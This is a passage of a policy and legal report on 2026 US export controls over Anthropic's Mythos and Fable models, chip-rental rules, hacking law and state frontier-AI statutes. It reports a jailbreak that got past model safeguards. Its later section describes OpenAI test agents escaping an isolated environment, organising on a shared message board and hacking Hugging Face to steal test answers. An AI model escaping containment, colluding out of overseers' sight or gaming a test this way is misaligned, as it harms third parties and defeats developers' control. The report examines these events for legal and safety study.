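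Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent countries negotiate guaranteed access, run some models on their own computers and keep open-weight models as a backup. They do not think most countries could train their own frontier models. They also say the danger to allies is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. An allied government that lost access to Fable 5 in June could still address such failings, for example by installing software updates.

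### The letter of 26 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. Members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation, and a customer with employees in Canada sued. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

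Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in Annex A of the letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) put the number of companies and institutions at more than 100. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

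An Indian engineer at a listed bank in New York could therefore use Mythos 5 again, while a hospital in Toronto could not. The license requirement for Fable 5 did not change, even though that version had stronger safeguards. The government was choosing which users to trust, and it could do that for a hundred organisations but not for the general public.

The list also affected American organisations not on it. Under the 12 June letter, a power company in Ohio with only American staff had never needed a license for its employees. But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved organisations, so a list of exemptions from an export rule in practice determined which customers in the United States could use the model.

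Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the risks of the "Covered Models" and had committed to work on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* notes that he did not elaborate on the commitment and that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the concerns. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list of organisations "at any time".

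In his letter, Lutnick called Anthropic's models "Covered Models," a term easily confused with "covered frontier model" in Executive Order 14409. The government did not finish the framework for designating covered frontier models until August, so Lutnick's label does not show that either model had met the NSA's threshold.

### Withdrawal with conditions

On 30 June, Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic no longer needed a license to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, or to release either model to a foreign person. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

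Lutnick attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, which suggests that something had changed since 12 June. One known change is that Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. Anthropic said it stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, it is harder to explain why the models had to go offline, unless other officials disagreed.

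The new classifier applied to Fable 5, and Anthropic announced no equivalent change to Mythos 5, so for that model the government probably relied on the company's promises and its control over who could use it. Spencer Fane lists three commitments by Anthropic mentioned in the 30 June letter: to proactively detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

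In its own announcement, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that significantly advance national-security capabilities, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The exact terms of its commitments to Commerce remain undisclosed, according to Spencer Fane.

Lutnick withdrew the license requirement but reserved the right to bring it back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reinstating it and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Other AI companies received no rule they could follow to avoid the same treatment.

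Anthropic proposed a way to judge the next jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scoring system based on the following questions:

1. How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do?
2. For how many different offensive tasks does it work?
3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
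4. How easily can someone find or learn the technique?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two questions. Scoring bypasses this way is a more useful way to define danger than listing product names, because it explains why one bypass matters more than another. But on the first question, the same jailbreak would score lower each time other models improved, and a rising NSA threshold would have the same problem. The company whose safeguards failed would also have an incentive to score the failure low, so the system would need an outside judge.

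### Who can use Mythos now

Foreign access to Mythos did not return immediately when the license requirement ended. On 30 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved US organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to other US and foreign partners. The National Law Review described the model as still limited to approved US institutions in the second half of July. No published rule required that limit by then, so the government still had influence over who could use the model after the license requirement had ended.

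In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals access with fewer safeguards. CNA reports that all three tiers of the program include Mythos 5.1 and future models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who can apply.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it permits |
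|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams protecting their own systems, operators of critical infrastructure, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and some individual researchers | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, and finding and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access | Company and government testing teams and security-testing firms, but not individuals | The same work, plus penetration testing and simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test |
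| Specialized Access | A small group of organisations with permission to test high-risk systems such as power grids and flight systems | The widest range of work, with the fewest blocks |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier automatically for the models they already use. The published description includes no joint review for the other tiers, so Anthropic apparently decides those applications itself.

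The access tier greatly affects what a user can do with the same model. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5, a less restricted model than Mythos, through 50 attempts at simulated multistage cyber operations. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked every attempt on the first request. With Defense Access, four attempts succeeded and the safeguards blocked the other 46 at some point. With Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34.

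Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again alongside a Fable version with stronger safeguards, and limited Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations, some of them outside the United States. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Data Ingenious, a software company in Jaipur, announced its access on 21 November. The company plans to use the model to find and fix flaws in its email platform and its AI software for businesses. It has not disclosed its access tier. Its chief executive wrote on X that Mythos 5.2 security was "now delivered to our customers", but the company said in its statement that the rollout was subject to technical validation and Anthropic's access conditions.

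## Whether online access to a model is an export

Anthropic's customers abroad sent questions to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over the internet and got answers back, without ever receiving a copy of either model. In his June letters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nonetheless required an export license for this access. He withdrew the requirement on 30 June without settling whether the law had allowed him to impose it.

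According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter of 12 June cited two sources of authority. One, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, and allows interim controls on emerging technology. The other, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, concerns foreign military intelligence. For the license requirement to cover a customer in Toronto, the government would have to show all of the following:

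1. The model is an "item" that export law covers, as either technology or software.
2. Letting someone use the model online counts as exporting or releasing it.
3. Commerce may impose the requirement by letter, without the consultation that normally comes before a new control.
4. The requirement may cover Canada as well as countries such as China and Russia.

### Whether a model is an item

The statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of something else. A drawing of a missile fin is technology because someone needs it to make the fin. To call Fable 5 technology, Commerce would have to identify what it is necessary for, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not do so in his letter. The EAR definition uses "required" instead of "necessary", which probably makes such an item harder to identify. That definition also includes the word "models",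 but the wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so its drafters were not thinking of large language models.

Model weights fit the definition better. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including, as Rozenshtein points out, some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

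The government could also call the running model software. That would remove one difficulty, because software does not have to be necessary for anything else, but it would make it harder to cover foreign people inside the United States. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, a translated version that people mostly can't. A model's billions of learned numbers look more like object code. If a court agreed, the letter could not have covered an Indian engineer using Fable 5 at a company in Ohio, and users like her were a large part of why Anthropic had to shut the models down for Americans too.

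The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the EAR's exclusion for published software. This argument seems weak by itself, since Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 and never gave out copies. It gets stronger if Commerce insists that giving people access to a model counts as releasing it, because by that standard Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, which starts to look like publication.

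### Whether online use releases the model

Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS said that a foreign customer's use of software on a provider's server is not an export, as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website when the firm wrote. BIS reasoned that a company selling computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS's more recent answer on penetration-testing software run from an American server follows the same logic.

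BIS has also been cautious about what counts as a release. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical access is not one either, because neither reveals the technology. A Fable 5 user sees no weights, architecture or source code. Reddie (2026) describes the difficulty in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*: the model stays in the country, and only access to its abilities crosses the border.

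Commerce might reply that users can extract the model through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another model. Anthropic has complained that foreign AI companies such as DeepSeek do this. Distillation does happen, but the essay compares it to reconstructing source code from object code, which a skilled engineer can do slowly. BIS does not treat handing over object code as a deemed export just because this is possible. Distillation also takes so many questions that it would justify limits on heavy users far more easily than a ban on a student asking for help with an essay.

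A better argument for the government is that some of a model's answers are themselves technology, as advice on developing intrusion software may be under entry 4E001.c. Rozenshtein raises this possibility. It avoids the question of release, because the user plainly receives the answer, and it is compatible with the advisory opinions, which do not protect a provider that transfers technology. A model can give a user a method she didn't have, whereas a rented computer gives her the results of her own program.

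However, this argument supports a much narrower control than the one Lutnick imposed. It would cover only certain answers to certain people, whereas his letter named two whole models and no category of answer. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend the wider ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. That argument depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak.

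The table shows whom a worldwide license requirement would cover, depending on what Commerce says it is controlling.

| Controlled item | Customer in Toronto using the model online | Indian engineer in Ohio using the model online | Indian engineer at Anthropic in California handling the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, as technology | No | No | Yes |
| Running model, as software | Only if online use counts as sending it abroad | No, if the model is like object code | No, if the model is like object code |
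| Individual answers, as technology | Yes, for answers containing controlled information | Yes, for the same answers | Yes, for the same answers |

Lutnick may also have drafted the letter badly. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that it "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all" (an API is a programming interface), according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. The letter required a license to export the models, so if online use is not an export, Anthropic did not need a license for its customers. Commerce clearly thought otherwise, because on 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for "deemed exports" of Mythos 5 to the foreign employees of approved organisations, who presumably used the model online. This is good evidence that he meant the letter to cover online use,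 but his intention does not change the EAR's definition of an export.

The Treasury has gone further in regulating online services. Its Russia sanctions cover some cloud services, and the Harvard essay considers whether Commerce could borrow that approach. The sanctions rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president power over many foreign transactions during a declared emergency. That act exempts "informational materials" from control, which arguably include a model's answers. Treasury has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter either, so neither department's powers clearly support what Lutnick did.

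### The power over emerging technology

Congress included section 4817 in the 2018 act to deal with new technologies that the control list did not yet cover. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* describes it as an interagency process with public notice and comment. BIS followed that process in 2018, when it asked for comments on a list of emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence. It also followed it later, when it asked the public how to identify "foundational" technologies, meaning established ones that might need stricter controls.

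The government has a decent argument from the text of section 4817(b)(1). The provision lets Commerce use interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a license, so Congress evidently had letters like Lutnick's in mind.

But the provision covers technology that the government has already identified through the process in the preceding subsection. In 2018 BIS asked for comments on artificial intelligence in general, which is not the same as identifying Fable 5 or models like it. If Commerce could send the letter first and identify the technology later, or never, the public process would be optional. "Interim" could also be read more generously, to cover a letter sent while the process is under way. Lutnick withdrew the requirement after 18 days, so nobody found out whether he planned a public rule.

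The missing process might have changed the outcome, because it requires agencies to consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology and whether a control would limit its spread. A public comment period would have let other companies test Anthropic's claim that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

### Military intelligence and the rest of the world

According to Mayer Brown, Section 744.22 lets BIS tell a company that specific exports of any item covered by the EAR need a license because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern. The item does not have to be identified as an emerging technology or be on the control list, so the repeal of ECCN 4E091 in November does not affect this power.

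The government's strongest argument is that a front company in Canada or any other country could buy access for a Chinese military unit. Kessler could add that a provider with hundreds of millions of accounts is unlikely to spot the front companies on its own.

This argument has no obvious limit. Goods of every kind can pass through Canada. If a remote possibility of diversion were enough, Commerce could require a license to export any item to any country, and the list of countries in section 744.22 would have no effect. BIS has usually identified a more specific risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce has regularly sent letters to semiconductor exporters about particular customers who might be involved in weapons work. The 2022 letter to Nvidia was broader, but it still covered only China and Russia. Just Security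 calls the reach of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

The term "military-intelligence" also leaves out civilian spy agencies such as China's Ministry of State Security. On 25 August 2026, six members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick about this gap, in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Wyden (2026). They explained that the 2018 act did not cover these agencies. Congress gave BIS power over them in 2022, and BIS proposed rules in 2024 but never finished them. As a result, the members wrote, American companies can still legally sell uncontrolled commercial products to Chinese civilian intelligence, even if they know the agency will use them for spying.

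Lutnick's choice of provision is therefore rather strange. He used a rule about one kind of intelligence agency to restrict a hospital in Toronto, though the unfinished rules would have let him name China's Ministry of State Security directly.

The letter from Wyden's colleagues also describes a power that might have been a better way to control hosted access. Since January 2021, the EAR have restricted Americans from supporting military-intelligence users in countries of concern, separately from the controls on items. Running a model for a Chinese military unit looks like support, whether or not it is an export. This restriction would not have justified cutting off Canadian customers, but it would have avoided the dispute over whether answering a question exports the model.

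### The House members' questions and Kessler's testimony

Four House members, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick about most of these problems on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) contains their 12 questions. They wanted to know:

- which statutes and regulations Commerce was relying on, and whether it had completed the interagency and public-notice process for emerging technology;
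- what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, and who had tested the models;
- whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard;
- when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether they gave it the facts and a chance to fix the problem;
- what would persuade Commerce to restore access, and who would decide;
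- whether other AI companies had received similar letters or would receive them.

They asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler gave some public answers in July, when he appeared before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, S&P Global reported.

Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. That is a reasonable defence of the letter under section 744.22, but a much weaker one under section 4817(b)(1), because technologies come under that provision through the interagency process. If Kessler's account is complete, the letter probably has to rest on section 744.22 alone, which is the provision with the list of countries.

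Kessler neither confirmed nor denied a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said CAISI, the testing centre elsewhere in Commerce, does such assessments. Commerce has not published one.

Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next AI company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that AI companies had now seen that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread when its developer stays outside the process in Executive Order 14409. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing system for models, but Kessler was telling companies that they could face a license requirement if they declined to take part. He also said he expected more rules on model releases.

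### Legion's lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company, sued the government in federal court in Washington (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and needed it to build and run its platform (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It also has employees in Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

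Legion argues that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It also claims in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers are protected informational materials. That protection comes from the emergency powers act, so it would matter most if the government fell back on that act to defend the order.

The focus on statutory limits is probably practical. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge a federal agency for acting unreasonably or skipping public comment. A company has a better chance in court if it can show that Commerce had no power to act.

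News coverage of *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* appears to stop at its filing, with no report of a ruling or dismissal. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the government an obvious argument for dismissal, because courts do not normally rule on an order that is no longer in effect. Legion could answer that the government should not escape review by withdrawing an order it can reissue, a right Lutnick expressly reserved. Judges sometimes accept this argument, though they tend to be less suspicious when government officials withdraw a challenged policy than when a private company stops a challenged practice.

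### Listing models publicly

Mayer Brown suggests a more open approach. Once Commerce knows which technical features worry it, BIS could publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that need controlling but have no entry yet. Every AI company could then check its own models against the published threshold.

BIS created the 0Y521 category in 2012. The Y stands for a letter that shows the type of item, so software goes in 0D521 and technology in 0E521. The Defense and State departments have to agree to each listing, which lasts a year unless BIS extends it. Exporters need a license to send a listed item to any country except Canada. In January 2020, BIS used the category for one kind of AI, software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images.

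A BIS listing would be a clear improvement on a private letter. If BIS listed closed models that can take over a defended company network without human help, the entry would apply to OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, and a company could dispute whether its model met the description. BIS would also have to choose between software and technology, which Lutnick's letter did not do.

The threshold for a listing would be hard to write because training compute is a poor measure of cyber skill and the NSA's test is classified. Reusing the phrase "specially designed" from the satellite-image entry would probably exclude general-purpose models, as it does in the intrusion-software entries. A listing would also not make online use an export. If BIS listed Mythos 5 under 0E521, Anthropic would need a license to copy the weights to Ireland, but a user in Dublin could still argue that she had received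 only answers.

### Renting chips abroad

On 19 November 2026 BIS published an interim rule that directly regulates remote access to advanced AI chips, but not to models. The rule closes a gap in earlier American restrictions, which covered sales of these chips to Chinese companies but still let those companies rent them from data centres in other countries (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

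The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance" to a company from a restricted country. The restricted countries are Macau and those in Country Group D:5, which includes China. The rule treats a subsidiary in Europe as a company from a restricted country if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one.

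Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s.

A data centre in Norway could rent 500 H100s to the Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese company without a license, since the chips' combined score is 7.9 million. But if a linked centre in Sweden that shared the same work rented the subsidiary another 300, BIS would count the two together, and the total of 12.6 million would exceed the limit. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 760 H100s could perform as many operations in a little over four months as DeepSeek-V3's main training run used. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low.

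BIS applied the license requirement to the chips, which cross borders, and avoided saying that renting out a computer is an export. If a data centre already has the chips and later starts renting them to a restricted company, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which also needs a license. According to the National Law Review (2026), centres that were already providing this much computing power must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Access used only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products in an online shop, does not count if the exporter files a report with BIS.

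WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose the whole rule. The rule restricts a service that foreign companies provide and makes a large exception to BIS's earlier advice that selling computing capacity falls outside the EAR. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the rule.

The rule does little to settle whether online access to an AI model on American servers is an export. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes it as a control on operators of data centres outside the United States, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia or a user in Paris who sends a question to a model in Virginia.

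It is less certain whether the control covers a provider that runs its model in Dublin for a Chinese customer. The control covers computing power provided indirectly, and WilmerHale thinks exporters may have to look at customers who provide AI models to restricted companies. Even if answering a customer's questions counts as providing computing power, the control would apply only if the customer used as much as 760 H100s supply. An attacker needs far less than that, judging by how cheaply GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's Zero Energy network. The control could slow a Chinese company that wants to train its own model, but it would hardly affect a Chinese hacker who uses another company's model.

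BIS also gave itself the power, under section 744.24, to tell a company by letter that specified items need a license because of the risk that a restricted data centre will use them. Lutnick had to stretch the meaning of an older provision to cover hosted models. The new one would be no easier to apply to them, because it covers chips and related items.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to give BIS clearer authority to regulate remote access to items covered by the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to Rozenshtein, and BIS had argued for it. WilmerHale reported on 18 November that it had not become law. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

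Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this authority in June. The bill is fair evidence of what lawmakers and BIS believed, but courts usually give little weight to unpassed bills, since Congress sometimes legislates to clarify a power an agency already has.

Even if the bill became law, Commerce would still have to show that the EAR covers a hosted model, because the bill applies to items the EAR already covers. The bill's supporters also describe its purpose as restricting foreign adversaries' remote access to technologies such as AI chips, which is narrower than requiring a license for every foreign customer.

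## Laws that define cyberattacks by harm or lack of permission

Export law depends on what a company sends and who receives it, so it does not apply to a hacker in Ohio who breaks into a bank in Ohio. Some of the laws that do apply depend on whether he had permission to use the bank's computers, and others on how much damage he did. Applying these laws does not require testing what a model can do, but it is hard when the intruder is an AI agent.

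### Permission under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, codified at 18 U.S.C. § 1030 as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* lists seven categories of conduct the Act prohibits, with both civil and criminal penalties. Most of the offences depend on whether someone used a computer "without authorization or exceeding authorized access". The Act protects any computer that affects interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means any computer connected to the internet.

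The broadest offence is intentionally accessing such a computer without authorization, or going beyond the access one has, and obtaining information as a result. It does not require damage, profit or special software. Someone who guesses an ex-husband's email password can commit this offence, and so can a spy who exploits a software flaw unknown to the vendor. A victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating, can also sue the intruder.

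The Act does not define "authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant had not exceeded his authorized access when he took money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use. As The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022) explains, the Act does not apply to people who are allowed to see the data but look at it for an improper purpose. So a bank employee who uses an AI model to copy customer files she is allowed to open has not broken the Act, though she may have broken other laws. She probably has broken it if the model gets her into files the bank had closed to her.

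The earlier library example is harder to classify because the site never checked whose card number the thief typed. In 2010 two men similarly collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from the phone company AT&T by changing an identification number in a web address. A jury convicted one of them, Andrew Auernheimer, of conspiring to break the Act. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The court did not decide whether fetching pages that a company had left open was unauthorized, so it is similarly unclear whether a person who tells an AI agent to try every card number would break the Act.

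### Good-faith research and cases involving AI

A penetration tester with a client's written permission clearly has authorization, but an independent researcher who looks for flaws in a company's website without asking may not. In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed prosecutors for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owners does not qualify, even if the person calls it research.

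The policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors and does not change the statute. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the policy has no effect on civil claims, so a company can still sue the researcher. States also have their own computer-crime laws.

The policy fits AI-assisted research fairly well because it depends on the researcher's purpose and care, regardless of the tools used. A researcher who runs an AI agent against a hospital's live patient system might fail the condition about avoiding harm, even if she meant to help. She would not need the policy if she ran the same agent against a copy of the software on her own laptop, because the computer would be hers.

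Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the Act, along with the identity-fraud and wire-fraud laws, against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order's examples include using AI agents to unlawfully take data that is then used for a crime. The order creates no new offence, so it applies only to conduct that is already illegal. The priority does not depend on whether the model meets the NSA's classified threshold, so it applies equally to a teenager who breaks into a school's computers with a small open-weight model and one who uses GPT-6 Astra.

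### An intrusion that no person intended

Congress wrote the Act for people who decide to break into a computer. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, essentially to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

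Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), says a human who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime. But the Act requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target. A court would have to decide whether a program can intend anything, and whether its intent counts as its operator's. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026) reports that several law firms have told clients that no court has yet considered this. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the same question about Anthropic, whose models broke into three organisations' systems during evaluations.

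The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the case may be simpler. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), he asks why the government is not charging OpenAI and how the attack differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the internet and crashed thousands of machines. He said he had not meant to do any damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorized access.

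The cases differ mainly in intent. Morris wanted his program on other people's computers, while OpenAI wanted its agents to stay where they were. Schneier's comparison gets stronger if a company keeps running such tests after its agents have broken out. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Even so, running a test despite a known risk looks more like recklessness than intent, and the Act's offences require intentional access.

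British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990, long before AI agents could find and exploit flaws on their own. The firm asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause such harm.

Civil negligence claims avoid the problem, because the victim has to show only that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. An article on Mondaq argues that negligence may suit the case better, since OpenAI chose to disable its safety classifiers and run models with offensive skills in an environment that did not contain them.

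Bonta chose other claims that also depend on OpenAI's own conduct. On 16 November he sued the company for public nuisance and unfair business practices, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants $2,500 per violation and an order requiring monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

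Agents also complicate the question of who can give permission. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) describes a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, which the federal appeals court for the western states heard in June. Some Amazon customers want Perplexity's agent to help them shop, and Amazon objects. If the customer's permission is not enough, security testers may also face legal risk. A library can hire a tester and let her agent log in, but the company that hosts the library's site may forbid agents.

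### Three states, one definition of a catastrophe

Bonta's claims, as reported, rest on general law, although California already had a statute on frontier AI. That statute, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, though some of its duties begin a year later.

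All three laws define "catastrophic risk" in almost identical words. For a cyberattack, the definition has these parts:

- **The model.** The developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning.
- **The harm.** There is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident.
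- **The conduct.** The model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

None of the three laws defines "cyberattack". They exclude harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, and they do not count a fall in share value as lost property. The billion-dollar figure is high, but US officials put the damage from NotPetya, a destructive Russian attack in 2017, at about $10 billion.

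Because of the condition about supervision, a model that helps a criminal gang attack a power grid probably does not meet the definition as long as the gang supervises it, however many people are hurt, but a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon meets it even if a terrorist directs every step.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Some events with lower thresholds also count. Stolen model weights or loss of control of a model qualify if they lead to death or bodily injury, and so does a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. The table applies these rules to invented incidents, each involving a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

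| Incident | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker launches an agent and leaves it alone, and it destroys $1.2 billion of bank records | Yes | More than $1 billion, with no supervision |
| The same agent destroys $600 million of records, and the bank's shares lose $700 million | No | The fall in share value doesn't count |
| The attacker approves every step, and the damage is $1.2 billion | Probably not | A human supervised the attack |
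| An unsupervised attack on hospitals seriously injures 51 patients | Yes | More than 50 people |
| The same attack seriously injures 50 patients | No | Not more than 50 |
| An agent escapes its developer's control and one patient is hurt | Yes | Loss of control causing bodily injury |
| A thief copies the model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No death or bodily injury |

The Hugging Face attack resembles the case of the escaped agent, except that no patient was injured. On 10 August a senior official in California's emergency-services office told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. But the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, says it is "far from clear" whether the attack had to be reported under the three laws.

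The deception category is the best argument that OpenAI had to report, because it doesn't require injury or a minimum loss. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing hacking, not whether its agents would deceive the company. Someone would still have to show that the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI and that this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Breaking out of a test environment isn't obviously deception, though organising the attack through an unapproved message board comes closer.

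OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Deadlines, penalties and audits

The laws differ more in how they work than in what they define.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred | 72 hours, on a similar test |
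| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

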